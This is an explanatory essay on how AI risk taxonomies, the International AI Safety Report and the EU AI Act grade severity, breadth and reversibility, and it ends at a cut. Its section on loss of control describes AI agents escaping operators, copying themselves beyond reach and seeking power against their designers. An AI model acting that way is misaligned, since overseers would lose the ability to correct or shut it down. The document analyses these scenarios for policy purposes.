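# How AI risk taxonomies and frontier safety frameworks record severity and reversibility

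## What severity, breadth and reversibility mean in risk assessment

An AI risk taxonomy sorts the harms AI might do into classes, such as discrimination, fraud, or help with building a weapon. A frontier safety framework is a policy in which a developer of the most capable AI models sets out which severe risks it tests for and what it will do if a model poses them. The harms these documents address range from an unfair decision on one job application to the deaths of millions, and the documents differ on how to grade those harms and whether to grade them at all. Much of their vocabulary comes from the older fields of human-rights practice and safety engineering.

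In both fields, risk has two parts. The US Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), the military standard known as MIL-STD-882E, defines risk as the severity of a mishap combined with the probability that it will occur. Severity is how bad a harm is if it happens, regardless of how likely it is. A plane crash is severe even for an airline that has never had one. The simplest way to combine the two parts is to multiply them, which gives an expected loss. A 1-in-100 chance of losing $10,000 and a one-in-a-million chance of losing $100 million both have an expected loss of $100. The two risks still differ, because a small firm can absorb a $10,000 loss, but a $100 million loss would end it permanently.

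Breadth is how many people, places or sectors a harm affects; some sources call it "scope" or "reach". Reversibility is whether anyone can return the people harmed, or the situation, to how they were before the harm. Some authors include breadth and reversibility in severity and others list them separately, so "severity" ratings in two documents can measure different things.

### Scale, scope and irremediable character

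The practice of treating breadth and reversibility as parts of severity comes from the United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2011), a standard for how states and companies should treat people affected by business. Under the commentary on Principle 14, which appears in Shift's *Pillar 2*, an online copy of the part on companies, severity depends on the "scale, scope and irremediable character" of an impact. Scale means gravity. Scope means the number of people harmed, including people harmed later, as often happens with pollution. An impact is irremediable to the extent that nobody can restore the victims to their situation before the harm.

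Under the Principles, what a company must do depends partly on its size, because small firms have less capacity and more informal procedures than large ones. But a small firm whose impacts are severe must take measures that match their severity.

The Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026) applies these measures to AI. The Council of Europe is a human-rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the European Union, and HUDERIA is its non-binding guidance for assessing what an AI system may do to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. A company or public body that follows it collects facts about the system and its setting, consults the people the system could affect when that seems worthwhile, assesses the possible impacts, and draws up a plan to deal with them. For each impact, the assessors estimate probability and severity, and severity again combines scale,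 scope and reversibility. A footnote cites the UN Principles as one source for that definition.

To judge scale, assessors ask who would suffer the gravest impact and whether some people would suffer the same harm more acutely than others. To judge scope, they estimate how many people would be harmed, for how long, and what proportion of a group would be harmed, which is called exposure. People on low incomes, for example, may have a high exposure to a model that allocates public benefits. Assessors also look for impacts that add up when several similar systems run side by side. To judge reversibility, they ask how much effort it would take to restore people to a situation similar or equivalent to the one before the harm. The answer depends on the victim as well as the harm. If a benefit payment stops by mistake for two months, it is a nuisance to a claimant with savings, but a claimant without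 savings may lose their home before the money arrives.

For breadth, the Council of Europe supplies graded examples:

| What assessors grade | Examples, from least to most |
|---|---|
| Geographic reach | A city police force's predictive system (local); a classifier for social-benefit eligibility (national); a social media platform's news recommender (global) |
| Number of people | A chatbot at a 60-employee charity for survivors of domestic violence (small); a filter for about 10,000 job applicants a year (moderate); a health insurer's system covering 1.2 million policy holders (large); a digital identity platform for over 50 million people (very large) |
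| Duration | Answers to tenants' questions about rent arrears (short-term); predictions of which pupils will fail (medium-term); risk ratings of visa and citizenship applications (long-term) |

That list has no such levels for reversibility, so assessors must rely on the question about effort and their own judgement. The wording is also sometimes inconsistent. Scale officially means seriousness, but one of the questions behind the table is at what "scale" a system will affect local, national or global populations, which concerns breadth.

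The guidance also does not specify how to combine the measures. Users may calculate a number, draw up a matrix or write rules, and the Council of Europe suggests only that they consider both grave harm to a few people and slight harm to many. Two competent teams could therefore follow the method and still rank one wrongful detention and a million small privacy breaches in opposite orders.

HUDERIA is firmer on how to respond to an impact. It ranks four responses from most to least preferred: avoid the harm, mitigate it, restore the people harmed, and compensate them. Which responses are available depends on how reversible the harm is. Restoration requires a harm that someone can undo, and compensation is for cases in which the other responses are neither possible nor effective. Delay can leave only the less preferred responses, and the guidance mentions the case in which waiting to act makes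 a harm less reversible.

### The engineer's severity scale

MIL-STD-882E covers the hazards of military equipment from design to disposal. Its severity scale has four categories, and a hazard belongs in a category if it could meet any one of that category's criteria.

| Category | Injury or illness | Environment | Monetary loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Death or permanent total disability | Irreversible significant impact | $10 million or more |
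| Critical | Permanent partial disability, or harm that may put at least three people in hospital | Reversible significant impact | $1 million to just under $10 million |
| Marginal | One or more lost work days | Reversible moderate impact | $100,000 to just under $1 million |
| Negligible | No lost work day | Minimal impact | Under $100,000 |

The top category, Catastrophic, covers "death, permanent total disability, irreversible significant environmental impact" and the $10 million loss. It has a lower limit but no upper one, so it includes both a hazard that could kill one mechanic and a hazard that could kill everyone in a city. The scale barely accounts for breadth, apart from the criterion of three people in hospital. Reversibility appears most clearly in the environmental column, where it separates Catastrophic from Critical.

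The top category has no upper limit, but this matters little for the standard's own purpose. Its users need to know which hazards to design out of a vehicle or a missile and who has to sign off on the ones that remain, and one possible death is enough to put a hazard in the top category. Under the standard, signs, training and protective equipment should not be the only defence against a hazard in either of the top two categories.

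The missing upper limit matters more when engineers combine severity with probability. They look up the two ratings in a grid to get a risk level of High, Serious, Medium or Low. An "improbable" hazard, generally one with odds below one in a million, is rated Medium whether its severity is Catastrophic or only Marginal, which can mean a single lost day of work. An improbable hazard that could kill a million people therefore gets the same level as one that could kill one person. The US Air Force's Arnold Engineering Development Complex merges the standard's Medium level into Low, and the squadron commander or director responsible can approve a Low risk.

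The Department of Defense amended the standard in September 2023, mainly to cover harm to civilians. *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status* (Hales, 2023) does not list the severity categories among the changes.

This tradition fits AI poorly for two reasons. First, the 2012 text defines a mishap as an event with unintentional results, so an attack that someone plans with a model does not count as one. Failure rates are also a poor guide to the probability of an attack when someone chooses its time and target. Second, the recommended measures apply before or during an accident. They are, in order, removing the hazard, changing the design, adding safety devices, providing warnings and training people. HUDERIA also covers restoration and compensation afterwards, which is probably why it needs a general measure of reversibility, while the 2012 text could describe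 reversibility with a few adjectives.

### Bounded and unbounded harm

None of these measures records what would limit a harm. An assessor can estimate that a system will affect 10,000 people without identifying what would keep it from affecting 10 million.

A harm is bounded if its mechanism limits how much damage one incident can do. A thief who gets into a bank account, for example, can take only what the account holds. The thief may go on to other accounts, but each is a separate theft, and the bank has a chance to notice in between. A harm is unbounded if its mechanism sets no limit short of the whole exposed population or system, usually because the harm spreads or sustains itself, as a transmissible disease does. If each infected person infects two others, one case leads to two, then four, and the twentieth round of infection adds about a million new cases (2²⁰ = 1,048,576) without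 anyone doing anything further to cause them. Growth slows when the disease runs short of people to infect or when somebody intervenes. If each case leads on average to only half a new case, the expected outbreak is two cases in total (1 + ½ + ¼ and so on), and the disease dies out. A fairly small change in how easily a harm spreads can therefore determine whether it grows or dies out.

Boundedness is separate from both severity and reversibility. A cloud of poison gas may kill everyone beneath it and still be bounded, because it thins out as it drifts. A cold can spread around the world and do little harm to most people who catch it. A harm can also be bounded but irreversible, as a single death is.

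The distinction matters because societies have mostly learned to handle dangerous technology by trial and error. An aircraft crashes, investigators find the faulty part, the manufacturer changes it, and later aircraft are safer. People die in the crash, but their number is limited, and the people who need the lesson are still there to use it. MIL-STD-882E incorporates this approach. Engineers are to look for hazards in mishap data and in lessons from older systems, and they should generally prefer measured frequencies, where available, to verbal estimates. Even monetary loss is largely the cost of repair, replacement and clean-up, which assumes that someone survives to do the work.

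A society can learn in this way only from incidents that it survives and can repair. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who classifies risks by their scope and severity, makes this point about threats to humanity's survival. Nobody can measure the frequency of such an event beforehand or investigate it afterwards.

The Council of Europe counts a phased roll-out as a way to reduce risk, since a pilot on a limited group lets the operator find problems before a wider release. This works well for a benefits classifier on trial in one town, because the classifier can harm only the people whose claims it handles. But if the harm can spread by itself, keeping the pilot small doesn't limit it, and the operator needs another way to contain it.

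### What exactly is reversible

When people call an AI risk reversible, they may mean that someone can repair the harm, that the operator can undo the decision to deploy the system, or that someone can recall a capability that has spread. A risk can easily be reversible in one of these senses but not in another.

Suppose a national agency uses a model to check benefit claims, and the model wrongly rejects thousands of them. The agency can switch the model off in an afternoon, so the decision to deploy it was reversible. The agency can also pay the arrears, but it cannot undo the evictions and illnesses that claimants suffered in the meantime. An assurance that the operator can always turn a system off therefore does not show that the harm is reversible.

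The spread of a capability is harder to reverse than the deployment or, often, the harm. A developer can withdraw access to a model it runs on its own computers, but if it publishes the model's weights (the numerical values produced by training), anyone with suitable hardware can run a downloaded copy, even after the developer deletes the original. A published method is also hard to withdraw, because people remember it. Such a release may do no harm for years, but it is already irreversible in the sense that the capability cannot be taken back.

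HUDERIA defines reversibility in terms of repairing the harm to people. In its list of technical risk factors, it also warns about systems with no safeguards for "reversibility or human intervention", where the word seems to mean the ability to undo what the system has done. Readers who see "irreversible" in an AI policy have to work out which meaning is intended from the context, which is sometimes unclear.

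### Catalogue, evidence review, law and company framework

How much a document needs to say about severity, breadth and reversibility depends on its purpose. The MIT AI Risk Repository catalogues risks that other authors have described so that users can find and compare them, and those users mainly need it to leave little out. In the International AI Safety Report, researchers tell policymakers how much is known about each risk and how good the evidence is. Laws such as the EU AI Act and the newer US statutes on the largest models create duties, so their drafters have to say who has those duties and when, in terms that a regulator or a court can apply. In a frontier safety framework, a company commits itself to certain safeguards before it goes further if tests show that a model can do a certain thing.

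A catalogue of risks can be useful without recording severity, but a statute that applies only to catastrophic harm has to specify how severe a harm must be, so that a developer can tell whether the statute applies.

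## Sorting risks without grading them: the MIT AI Risk Repository and the International AI Safety Report

The MIT AI Risk Repository and the International AI Safety Report both describe AI risks and leave the ranking to their readers. An auditor of hiring software and a ministry preparing for epidemics can work from the same list of risks, but they would rank them differently. The repository is a database with fixed columns, so it can record severity only if it has a column for it. The Safety Report reviews evidence in prose, so it can discuss severity wherever that is relevant, and it does so in much more detail for some risks than for others.

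### How the repository collects its risks

*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) describes how a team led from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) built the database. The team gathered its risks from existing lists, which were hard to combine. For example, "privacy" might refer to different harms in two lists.

In April 2024 the team searched an academic database and seven preprint servers for papers that propose a classification of AI risks. Together with suggestions from experts, this produced 17,288 records. To save time, the team used software that learns from each accept-or-reject decision and moves the most promising records to the front of the queue. The software once placed a paper the team already knew to be essential several thousand places down the queue, and the reviewers reached it only after switching to a different model, which put it among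 the first two. They screened 7,945 records, read 91 documents in full and kept 43. By March 2025 experts had recommended another 44 documents, of which 22 qualified, bringing the total to 65 documents and 1,612 risks. The database is still growing, and the MIT AI Risk Initiative's page for the live version, *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, lists over 1,700 risks from 74 frameworks.

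The repository's inclusion rules limit what it can record about severity. A document had to propose a general classification of risks, so the team left out papers on a single kind of risk or a single industry. It also left out papers that discuss the consequences of AI without naming specific risks. The specialists most likely to have measured a harm are therefore mostly absent. For example, an estimate of how many people an engineered pathogen could kill would not qualify, because it covers only one kind of risk.

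Five of the authors copied the risks into a spreadsheet. For each risk, they recorded details of the source, the page number, and the name and description of the risk category and any subcategory. They kept to the source's wording and tried not to guess what its author had meant.

### Two taxonomies

Some of the lists that Slattery and colleagues found explained how, when or why a risk arises, and others named particular hazards and harms. A broad category such as "humans create dangerous AI by mistake" has no counterpart in a list with entries like "noisy training data", so the team made two taxonomies and coded each risk with both.

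The MIT AI Risk Repository's two taxonomies come from best-fit framework synthesis, a method in which researchers take the published scheme that best suits their purpose, try to code their material with it, and change it wherever something doesn't fit. The causal taxonomy started as computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's 2016 list of pathways to dangerous AI. The domain taxonomy started as a 2022 classification of language-model risks by Laura Weidinger and colleagues at DeepMind. None of that classification's six areas suited failures of AI safety, so the repository added a seventh for them.

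The causal taxonomy has three variables:

- Entity is whoever or whatever the source presents as the cause, either a human or an AI system.
- Intent is whether the risk is an expected or an unexpected outcome of pursuing a goal.
- Timing is whether the risk arises before or after deployment, which the team takes to mean use by end users and not just by developers.

Each variable also has the value "other", for risks that are unclear or that fit both options.

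The domain taxonomy has seven domains and 24 subdomains. The table gives each domain's share of the risks in the 1,612-risk version and the share of the 65 documents that mention the domain.

| Domain | Examples of subdomains | Share of risks | Share of documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | AI pursuing its own goals; lack of capability or robustness | 26% | 75% |
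| Socioeconomic and environmental harms | Increased inequality; governance failure | 19% | 76% |
| Malicious actors and misuse | Fraud and scams; cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 16% | 71% |
| Discrimination and toxicity | Unfair discrimination; exposure to toxic content | 15% | 70% |
| Privacy and security | Leaks of sensitive information; attacks on AI systems | 12% | 68% |
| Human-computer interaction | Overreliance; loss of human agency | 7% | 49% |
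| Misinformation | False information; loss of a shared reality | 4% | 46% |

An example that Slattery and colleagues use to explain Yampolskiy's scheme shows how coding works. In it, a person has a language model write fake news for political gain. An extractor copies the risk's name, description and page number into the spreadsheet. A coder then records the entity as Human because a person causes the risk, the intent as Intentional because that person expects and wants the outcome, and the timing as Post-deployment because the model is already available to users.

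Choosing the domain takes more thought, because the case could go under Misinformation or under Malicious actors and misuse. The domains overlap, but each risk gets only one code, so the coder has to choose the most relevant domain. The Misinformation subdomain on false information covers what AI systems spread inadvertently, so deliberate fake news goes under Malicious actors and misuse, in the subdomain "Disinformation, surveillance, and influence at scale".

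The finished row would be the same whether the fake story changed a few votes in a town council or convinced half a country that its election was a fraud. It would also be the same whether a correction repaired the damage the next morning or nobody ever believed it.

### What the percentages count

The team could apply the causal taxonomy to 1,390 of the 1,612 risks. Of the rest, 135 gave too little information and 87 did not meet the team's definition of a risk. Sources attributed 41% of the risks to AI systems and 39% to humans. They presented 34% as intentional and 35% as unintentional, and 62% as arising after deployment and 13% before. The most common combination, at 18%, was intentional harm by a human after deployment, as in the fake-news example. Unintentional harm by an AI system after deployment came next, at 15%.

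These percentages count entries in the literature, and readers can easily mistake them for measures of danger. Exposure to toxic content makes up 8% of the risks but appears in only 33% of the documents, while cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm make up 5% of the risks but appear in 57% of the documents. This is probably because documents that cover toxic content split it into many separate entries, such as hate speech, extremism and pornography. Splitting one risk into six categories gives it six times the weight in the count, regardless of its severity.

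The repository also reflects gaps in the literature. The average document covers 8 of the 24 subdomains, and the broadest covers 19. The welfare and rights of AI systems account for less than 1% of the risks and appear in 3% of the documents. These percentages show that few people have classified the subject, but they don't measure its importance. They also depend on individual judgement in borderline cases, because one reviewer coded each risk and discussed it with the team only where that seemed relevant.

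### No column for severity

Slattery and colleagues list no field for severity, breadth or reversibility. On the live page, the MIT AI Risk Initiative describes each entry as linked to its source, to quotations and page numbers, and to the two taxonomies. If an author called a risk catastrophic, the word may appear in the quotation, but free text gives users no scale for sorting the entries.

Only eight of the 65 documents in the database define risk explicitly, and six of those combine likelihood with severity, magnitude or consequence, much as the US Department of Defense does. Slattery and colleagues chose a broader definition from the Society for Risk Analysis, "the possibility of an unfortunate occurrence" related to developing or deploying AI. This definition sets no minimum severity, so it covers both a rude chatbot reply and a war.

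The MIT AI Risk Repository leaves the grading of risks to its users. It suggests using its taxonomies to set priorities, for instance with ratings from experts. It also acknowledges that applying a published framework imposes a particular perspective, so the result may no longer match how the original authors understood their own risks. Coding the sources' exact wording was meant to reduce that mismatch. It also makes a severity score hard to include, because a coder who may record only what a source states would have to leave the score blank wherever the source didn't state severity.

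### Malware, drones and pathogens in one subdomain

The lack of a severity field matters most in the subdomain "Cyberattacks, weapon development or use, and mass harm". Slattery and colleagues describe it as including cheap malware, malware that copies itself, drones that choose their own targets, attacks on power grids, new bioweapons and AI in the control of nuclear arsenals. The subdomain is numbered 4.2 in the paper but 4.3 on the live page, where it has swapped places with fraud.

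Some of these harms are bounded, such as a drone strike or a nerve-agent attack, and others are unbounded, such as an epidemic or malware that spreads from machine to machine. But if a source describes someone deliberately using a deployed AI system to cause any of them, the entry gets the same four codes: human, intentional, post-deployment, and this subdomain.

Because the taxonomy sorts mostly by cause and subject, it also spreads the gravest risks across several subdomains. Weapons development appears again under "AI possessing dangerous capabilities", in the AI safety domain. An AI system that seeks power against its designers' wishes comes under "AI pursuing its own goals". A user looking for every risk that could kill a great many people must therefore search at least three subdomains and read past lesser harms in each.

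The labels reflect breadth to a small extent. Disinformation "at scale" is separate from fraud and "targeted" manipulation, although the same deepfake software can be used for both. Reversibility appears only in the descriptions, so a user who filters the database gets brief and lasting harms together. Slattery and colleagues write that toxic content may cause a moment's discomfort or lasting psychological harm, and that the victim of a deepfake can keep losing jobs and friends after everyone knows the material is fake.

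### Three categories by origin

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reviews the evidence on general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can do many kinds of task. Governments started the series after a 2023 summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in England. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominate members of its advisory panel. The report makes no policy recommendations.

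They sort eight risks into three categories. Malicious use covers harm that someone causes on purpose: criminal use of AI-generated content, manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons. Malfunctions are cases in which the AI system fails or behaves unexpectedly, either through ordinary unreliability or through loss of control. Systemic risks come from wide deployment across society and the economy, and the two examples are effects on the labour market and on human autonomy. (The EU AI Act uses "systemic risk" for something else, a risk of large-scale harm from general-purpose models.)

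All three categories group harms by source, regardless of severity. Malicious use includes both a scam call in a cloned voice and a chemical attack. Malfunctions range from an invented citation in a lawyer's brief to human extinction. Bengio and colleagues state that the categories overlap and that including a risk doesn't imply that it is likely or severe.

If the International AI Safety Report leaves out a risk, that doesn't imply the risk is slight, either. The 2026 edition concentrates on "emerging" risks at the frontier of AI capabilities, where its writers think scientific understanding is thinnest. They dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, which the 2025 edition covered, partly because other bodies assess them. Discrimination and toxicity make up 15% of the risks in the MIT repository, but the 2026 edition has no section on them.

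### How severity enters the prose

The International AI Safety Report describes real cases of fraud, in which executives have authorised transfers of millions and ordinary people have sent smaller sums to impostors posing as loved ones. In a survey of over 16,000 people in ten countries, 2.2% said that someone had generated intimate images of them without their consent. The report calls some of the documented harm serious but gives no total or typical loss, because nobody has the data. Most of the evidence comes from incident databases and journalism, and embarrassed victims often don't report what happened.

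For cyberattacks, there are plenty of figures but the cause is uncertain. One security company counted 87% more ransomware attacks on industrial organisations than in the year before. The use of AI may explain such increases, but so could better detection, and Bengio and colleagues leave open whether AI has made attacks more severe overall. They do grade AI's contribution to each trend, which is separate from how much damage the attacks do. They think AI very likely contributed to the rise in phishing and deepfakes, and that it was probably secondary to other factors in the theft of data and passwords.

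The International AI Safety Report's section on biological and chemical weapons contains little about severity. It doesn't estimate how many people such a weapon might kill, and the phrase "severe harm" appears only in a quotation from OpenAI's safety framework. The report presumably takes for granted that these weapons can kill many people. It examines how much AI helps someone make one. In one study, OpenAI's o3 model did better than 94% of experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory procedures. A recent experiment found that AI gave substantial help with harmless tasks that stand in for acquiring a bioweapon, whereas earlier experiments had found little or no effect.

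This is useful evidence about likelihood, but it doesn't record an important difference in severity. Bengio and colleagues treat biological and chemical weapons together, although some pathogens spread between people and chemicals don't. If AI helped equally with both, a transmissible pathogen would still be the greater danger. They do note that nobody can recall released model weights, which matters for both kinds of weapon, and that many of the specialised AI tools for biology are open to anyone.

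Economists disagree about how severe AI's effects on the labour market will be. Some expect new jobs to replace those lost, while others think wages and employment would fall substantially if AI came to do nearly every task better than people. The early evidence is mixed. National studies in Denmark and the United States found no link between AI use and overall employment, but other studies found fewer jobs for young workers in the occupations most exposed to AI. On one online platform, writers' monthly earnings fell by 5.2% within four months of ChatGPT's release.

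The International AI Safety Report also discusses reversibility, without using the word. Earlier waves of automation caused serious hardship to the workers they displaced, though many workers saw strong wage gains in the longer term. An economy can recover even if some of the displaced workers never do. On human autonomy, the report says it is hard to tell a short adjustment from a lasting change. In one clinical study, doctors became about 6% worse at finding tumours unaided after three months with AI support. The harm is much smaller if the skill comes back with practice, but there are few long-term studies of such effects.

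The severity of an ordinary reliability failure depends on where people use the system. A wrong answer matters more in a hospital than in a trivia quiz. AI agents act without waiting for approval, so people have fewer chances to catch an error before it does damage.

Bengio and colleagues write in their conclusion that, for most risks, there is still little systematic data on how common or severe AI-related harms are. The 2025 edition defined risk as the combination of the probability and severity of a harm, so for most risks the series lacks good measurements of at least one of these, and often both. Ranking the risks by size would have to rest mainly on judgement.

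### A definition with reversibility in it

The risks chapter of the International AI Safety Report defines loss-of-control scenarios as ones in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". Reversibility is therefore part of the definition. If an AI agent escapes its operators and they easily shut it down the next day, the episode doesn't count as loss of control. Fraud and cyberattacks carry no such condition, so a cyberattack still counts as one even if the victim restores everything from backups the same day.

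Under this definition, a 1% probability of loss of control covers only the cases in which an AI system escapes human control and people can't undo it, or can undo it only at extreme cost. Less serious escapes could be far more common.

The executive summary and the glossary word the condition differently, as "no clear path to regaining control". The two versions usually agree, but an event can meet one and not the other. Operators might know exactly how to regain control, by switching off every data centre that a system could be using, but find the cost ruinous. That meets the definition in the chapter but arguably not the one in the glossary. Or nobody might see a way to regain control for a week, until an engineer finds an inexpensive one. The situation during that week would meet the glossary's definition, although regaining control turned out to be neither impossible nor very costly.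 The report also puts no figure on "extremely costly", so two assessors could classify the same event differently.

Under either wording, the loss of control itself is hard to reverse, not necessarily any harm to people. For example, a program might copy itself beyond anyone's reach but do no harm beyond wasting electricity.

The International AI Safety Report therefore discusses severity separately. It describes loss of control as a risk of uncertain likelihood and potentially extreme severity. Some experts think human extinction is a plausible outcome, while others think that AI systems will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring would catch them in time. Based on evidence published before December 2025, the report concludes that AI systems at the time were not capable of it. It names three features of a deployment that affect how bad the outcome could be: how critical the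 surrounding systems are, what resources the AI can reach, and what it has permission to do. For example, an AI system with access to cloud computing has opportunities to copy itself that a customer-service chatbot lacks.

Severity also helps to set the boundary of the section on loss of control, which covers only particularly severe scenarios and leaves today's unintended behaviour to the section on reliability. It also excludes a slower loss, in which people come to rely on AI for so many decisions that they can no longer take back control of them. The section on human autonomy partly covers similar scenarios. This slower loss could be just as hard to reverse, but a reader who looks for irreversible outcomes only under "loss of control" would miss it.

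### Whether to leave the ranking to users

One reason to describe risks without ranking them is that people disagree about values. Deciding whether a thousand wrongful arrests are worse than ten thousand lost jobs requires weighing liberty against work, and governments weigh them differently. The Safety Report's advisory panel includes nominees from China, the European Union, India and Saudi Arabia. Bengio and colleagues want policymakers to share the same science but "act in accordance with their community's unique values and needs". They report that their contributors differ on how severe the risks may become, so an official ranking would either have hidden that disagreement or never have been published.

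Thin evidence is another reason not to grade the risks. If the database rated the severity of AI-enabled fraud 7 out of 10, users would copy the 7 into slides and risk registers, and few would ask where it came from. Slattery and colleagues were also writing for policymakers, auditors, academics and companies, and no single ranking would suit all of them.

The obvious objection to an unranked list is that eight risks in eight sections look roughly equal in size. An official who sees an invented legal citation and human extinction under one heading gets no help in dividing a budget between them. People who receive no ranking will also make their own from whatever is at hand, such as the number of entries in a database or pages in a chapter, neither of which measures severity.

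Defenders of the approach can reply that leaving a list unranked does not imply that its items are equal, and Bengio and colleagues warn readers against that kind of inference. Many entries also have no single severity to record. A cyberattack can deface a shop's website or black out a city, and one score for both would be worse than no score. Users who need a ranking can add their own ratings to the shared list, and must then justify them.

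That is a good reason not to have one official ranking, but a weaker reason to leave out breadth and reversibility, which are closer to matters of fact. People who disagree about how bad it is to lose a job can still agree on whether the victims of a harm can be restored, or whether the harm spreads from one victim to the next. The repository's coders already record intent, which is no easier to establish, and they put 31% of the risks under "other" because the source is unclear or covers both options. A column for reversibility could work the same way. Most of its cells would probably read "other" at first, because coders are allowed to record only what their sources state, but users could see how rarely people who classify AI risks say whether the harm can be repaired.

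## Systemic risk in EU law, with reversibility as one listed factor

EU law lists features that make an AI risk more serious and has a company or regulator consider them together, rather than ranking risks on a single scale. Several of these lists include reversibility, along with features such as speed and reach, but it rarely decides an assessment on its own.

The argument for a list is that any single measure would rank some risks wrongly. Counting deaths would miss the manipulation of an election, and ranking by irreversibility alone would put one accidental death above a month-long national power cut. A list also lets regulators assess risks that legislators did not foresee. But without weights, a list doesn't help when a risk is high on some features and low on others. HUDERIA, which counts reversibility as part of severity, has the same problem.

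The EU's AI Act, which came into force on 1 August 2024, has separate rules for AI systems and general-purpose AI models. The rules for a system depend on its use, with heavy duties for "high-risk" uses such as screening job applicants. Developers supply general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, to other companies to build into their products. If a model has "systemic risk", its provider must test it, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

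### The definition, element by element

The European Commission's *Article 3*, the official online text of the Act's definitions, limits systemic risk to risks specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. Such a risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, because of either the models' reach or actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread "at scale across the value chain".

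A model has high-impact capabilities if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models, so the standard moves as models improve. Despite the name, the test does not measure impact. If one of the best models of its year can help someone plan a serious cyberattack, its abilities may be ordinary a few years later. The risk may then no longer be specific to high-impact capabilities, although the attack would do as much damage as before. In its published answers on the Act, the European Commission accepts that the set of models will change and mentions that society may adapt to more advanced ones. Relying on adaptation is reasonable for software flaws, since defenders can use the same tools to find and fix them, but it is less reassuring for a pathogen, because a vaccine may take years to develop.

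The words "specific to" also exclude harms that far weaker models can cause equally well. A biased model that sorts job applications may harm a great many people, but if a simple program from ten years ago could do the same, the harm is hard to attribute to frontier capabilities.

The definition treats reach, a form of breadth, as an alternative to harmful effects. A model could therefore have a significant impact on the market through its number of users before anyone shows that it harms them. Under Annex XIII of the Act, as adopted in 2024, regulators presume a high impact on the market once a provider has made a model available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. The definition has no comparable figure for deaths or financial loss.

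The list of effects covers kinds of harm without ranking them. It includes reasonably foreseeable harm, so a risk can qualify before any harm occurs. The only word about size is "significant", which describes the impact on the market. A court would have to decide how to weigh different kinds of harm against each other, such as many wrongful refusals of credit against one chemical attack.

The value chain runs from the company that trains a model, through the companies that build products with it, to the people who use those products. If a model tends to write insecure code, the same weakness can appear in thousands of unrelated programs. The wording suits weapons less well, because a person who plans a poisoning with a chatbot harms people outside the chain, even though the chatbot's dangerous ability reached that person through it. Propagation through the value chain also differs from the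 spread of an unbounded harm, because an insecure line of code reaches only the products that contain it, unless an attacker writes malware that spreads between them.

None of the elements mentions reversibility. A risk can be systemic even if society could repair all the damage within a week.

### Training compute as a stand-in for capability

The European Commission's *Article 51* sets out which models have systemic risk. A model qualifies if technical evaluation shows that it has high-impact capabilities, or if the Commission decides that it has equivalent capabilities or impact. A model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic, such as multiplications). Running continuously, 10,000 processors that each did 10¹⁵ operations a second would reach this threshold in just under twelve days.

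The total includes all the computation used to make a model more capable before release, including generating synthetic training data and later fine-tuning. *Recital 111*, which explains the article, describes computation as "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities". It also mentions other criteria for the European Commission's individual decisions, such as the number of users, the model's autonomy and the tools it can use.

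To judge severity from an approximation of capability, a regulator would also have to know which harms those capabilities make possible and how bad each would be. Suppose two developers each use 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train a model, and one removes detailed virology from the training data while the other keeps it. The law makes the same presumption about both models. The count is also the same whether a developer keeps the model on its own computers or publishes the weights, even though nobody can recall published weights. A specialised biological model might need far less computation and still help with something worse, but it would probably fall outside these rules because it isn't general-purpose.

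The threshold is practical because a developer can calculate the figure before the model has any users, and it leaves less to dispute than an estimate of possible deaths would. According to Recital 111, people may understand a model's full capabilities only after its release. Since the presumption only brings a model under the rules, the provider can assess severity afterwards. The order is slightly odd, though, because a company learns that its model has systemic risk before it has to identify the risks.

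The experts who chaired the drafting of the EU's code for these models thought the threshold would soon cover too many of them. In a statement published with the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they wrote that they had assumed only about 5 to 15 providers would have systemic-risk duties, but they cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass 10²⁵ within a few years. They asked the Commission to update the figure, consider thresholds based on capability, and give providers a quick way to contest the presumption.

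The European Commission can change the threshold, which was still 10²⁵ in the consolidated text of 27 July 2026. That text incorporates the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation amending the Act.

### Reversibility in the rest of the Act

The Act uses reversibility for a different purpose in Article 7, which lets the Commission add uses to the list of high-risk AI systems. A new use must belong to an area already on the list and pose at least as much risk as the systems already listed. As adopted in 2024, the article has eleven criteria for judging that risk. They include the intensity of the possible harm, how many people it could affect, whether those people can opt out, and how easily someone can correct or reverse the system's outcome with the technical means available.

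Article 7 adds that an outcome with an adverse impact on health, safety or fundamental rights never counts as easily reversible. The Commission therefore does not have to decide whether a payment can make up for a wrongful arrest. However, the reversibility criterion then does little to distinguish one use from another, because Article 7 concerns only uses that risk such an impact. A correction could still matter if it came before the outcome affected anyone, for example if a clerk noticed a wrong benefit decision before sending the letter.

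The Act's definition of a serious incident treats reversibility as a strict condition, but for only one kind of harm. An incident is serious if an AI system directly or indirectly causes any of the following:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health;
- a "serious and irreversible disruption" of the management or operation of critical infrastructure;
- an infringement of EU legal obligations that protect fundamental rights;
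- serious harm to property or the environment.

Because of the word "and", a disruption of infrastructure must be both serious and irreversible. If an AI system shut down a region's electricity for three days and engineers then restored it completely, the disruption would be serious but, on a literal reading, not irreversible. The incident would still count under another item if a patient died or the outage ruined a factory. Engineers eventually restore most networks, so a literal reading leaves few cases for the second item. A regulator could read "irreversible" as including permanent losses during the outage, but in the text the word describes the disruption itself.

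### How the Code of Practice identifies a systemic risk

The Act leaves providers to work out the details of their duties, and the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* offers one way to do so. In July 2025, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, independent experts appointed by the Commission, published its chapter on safety and security for models with systemic risk. Yoshua Bengio, who also led the International AI Safety Report, chaired the group on technical risk mitigation.

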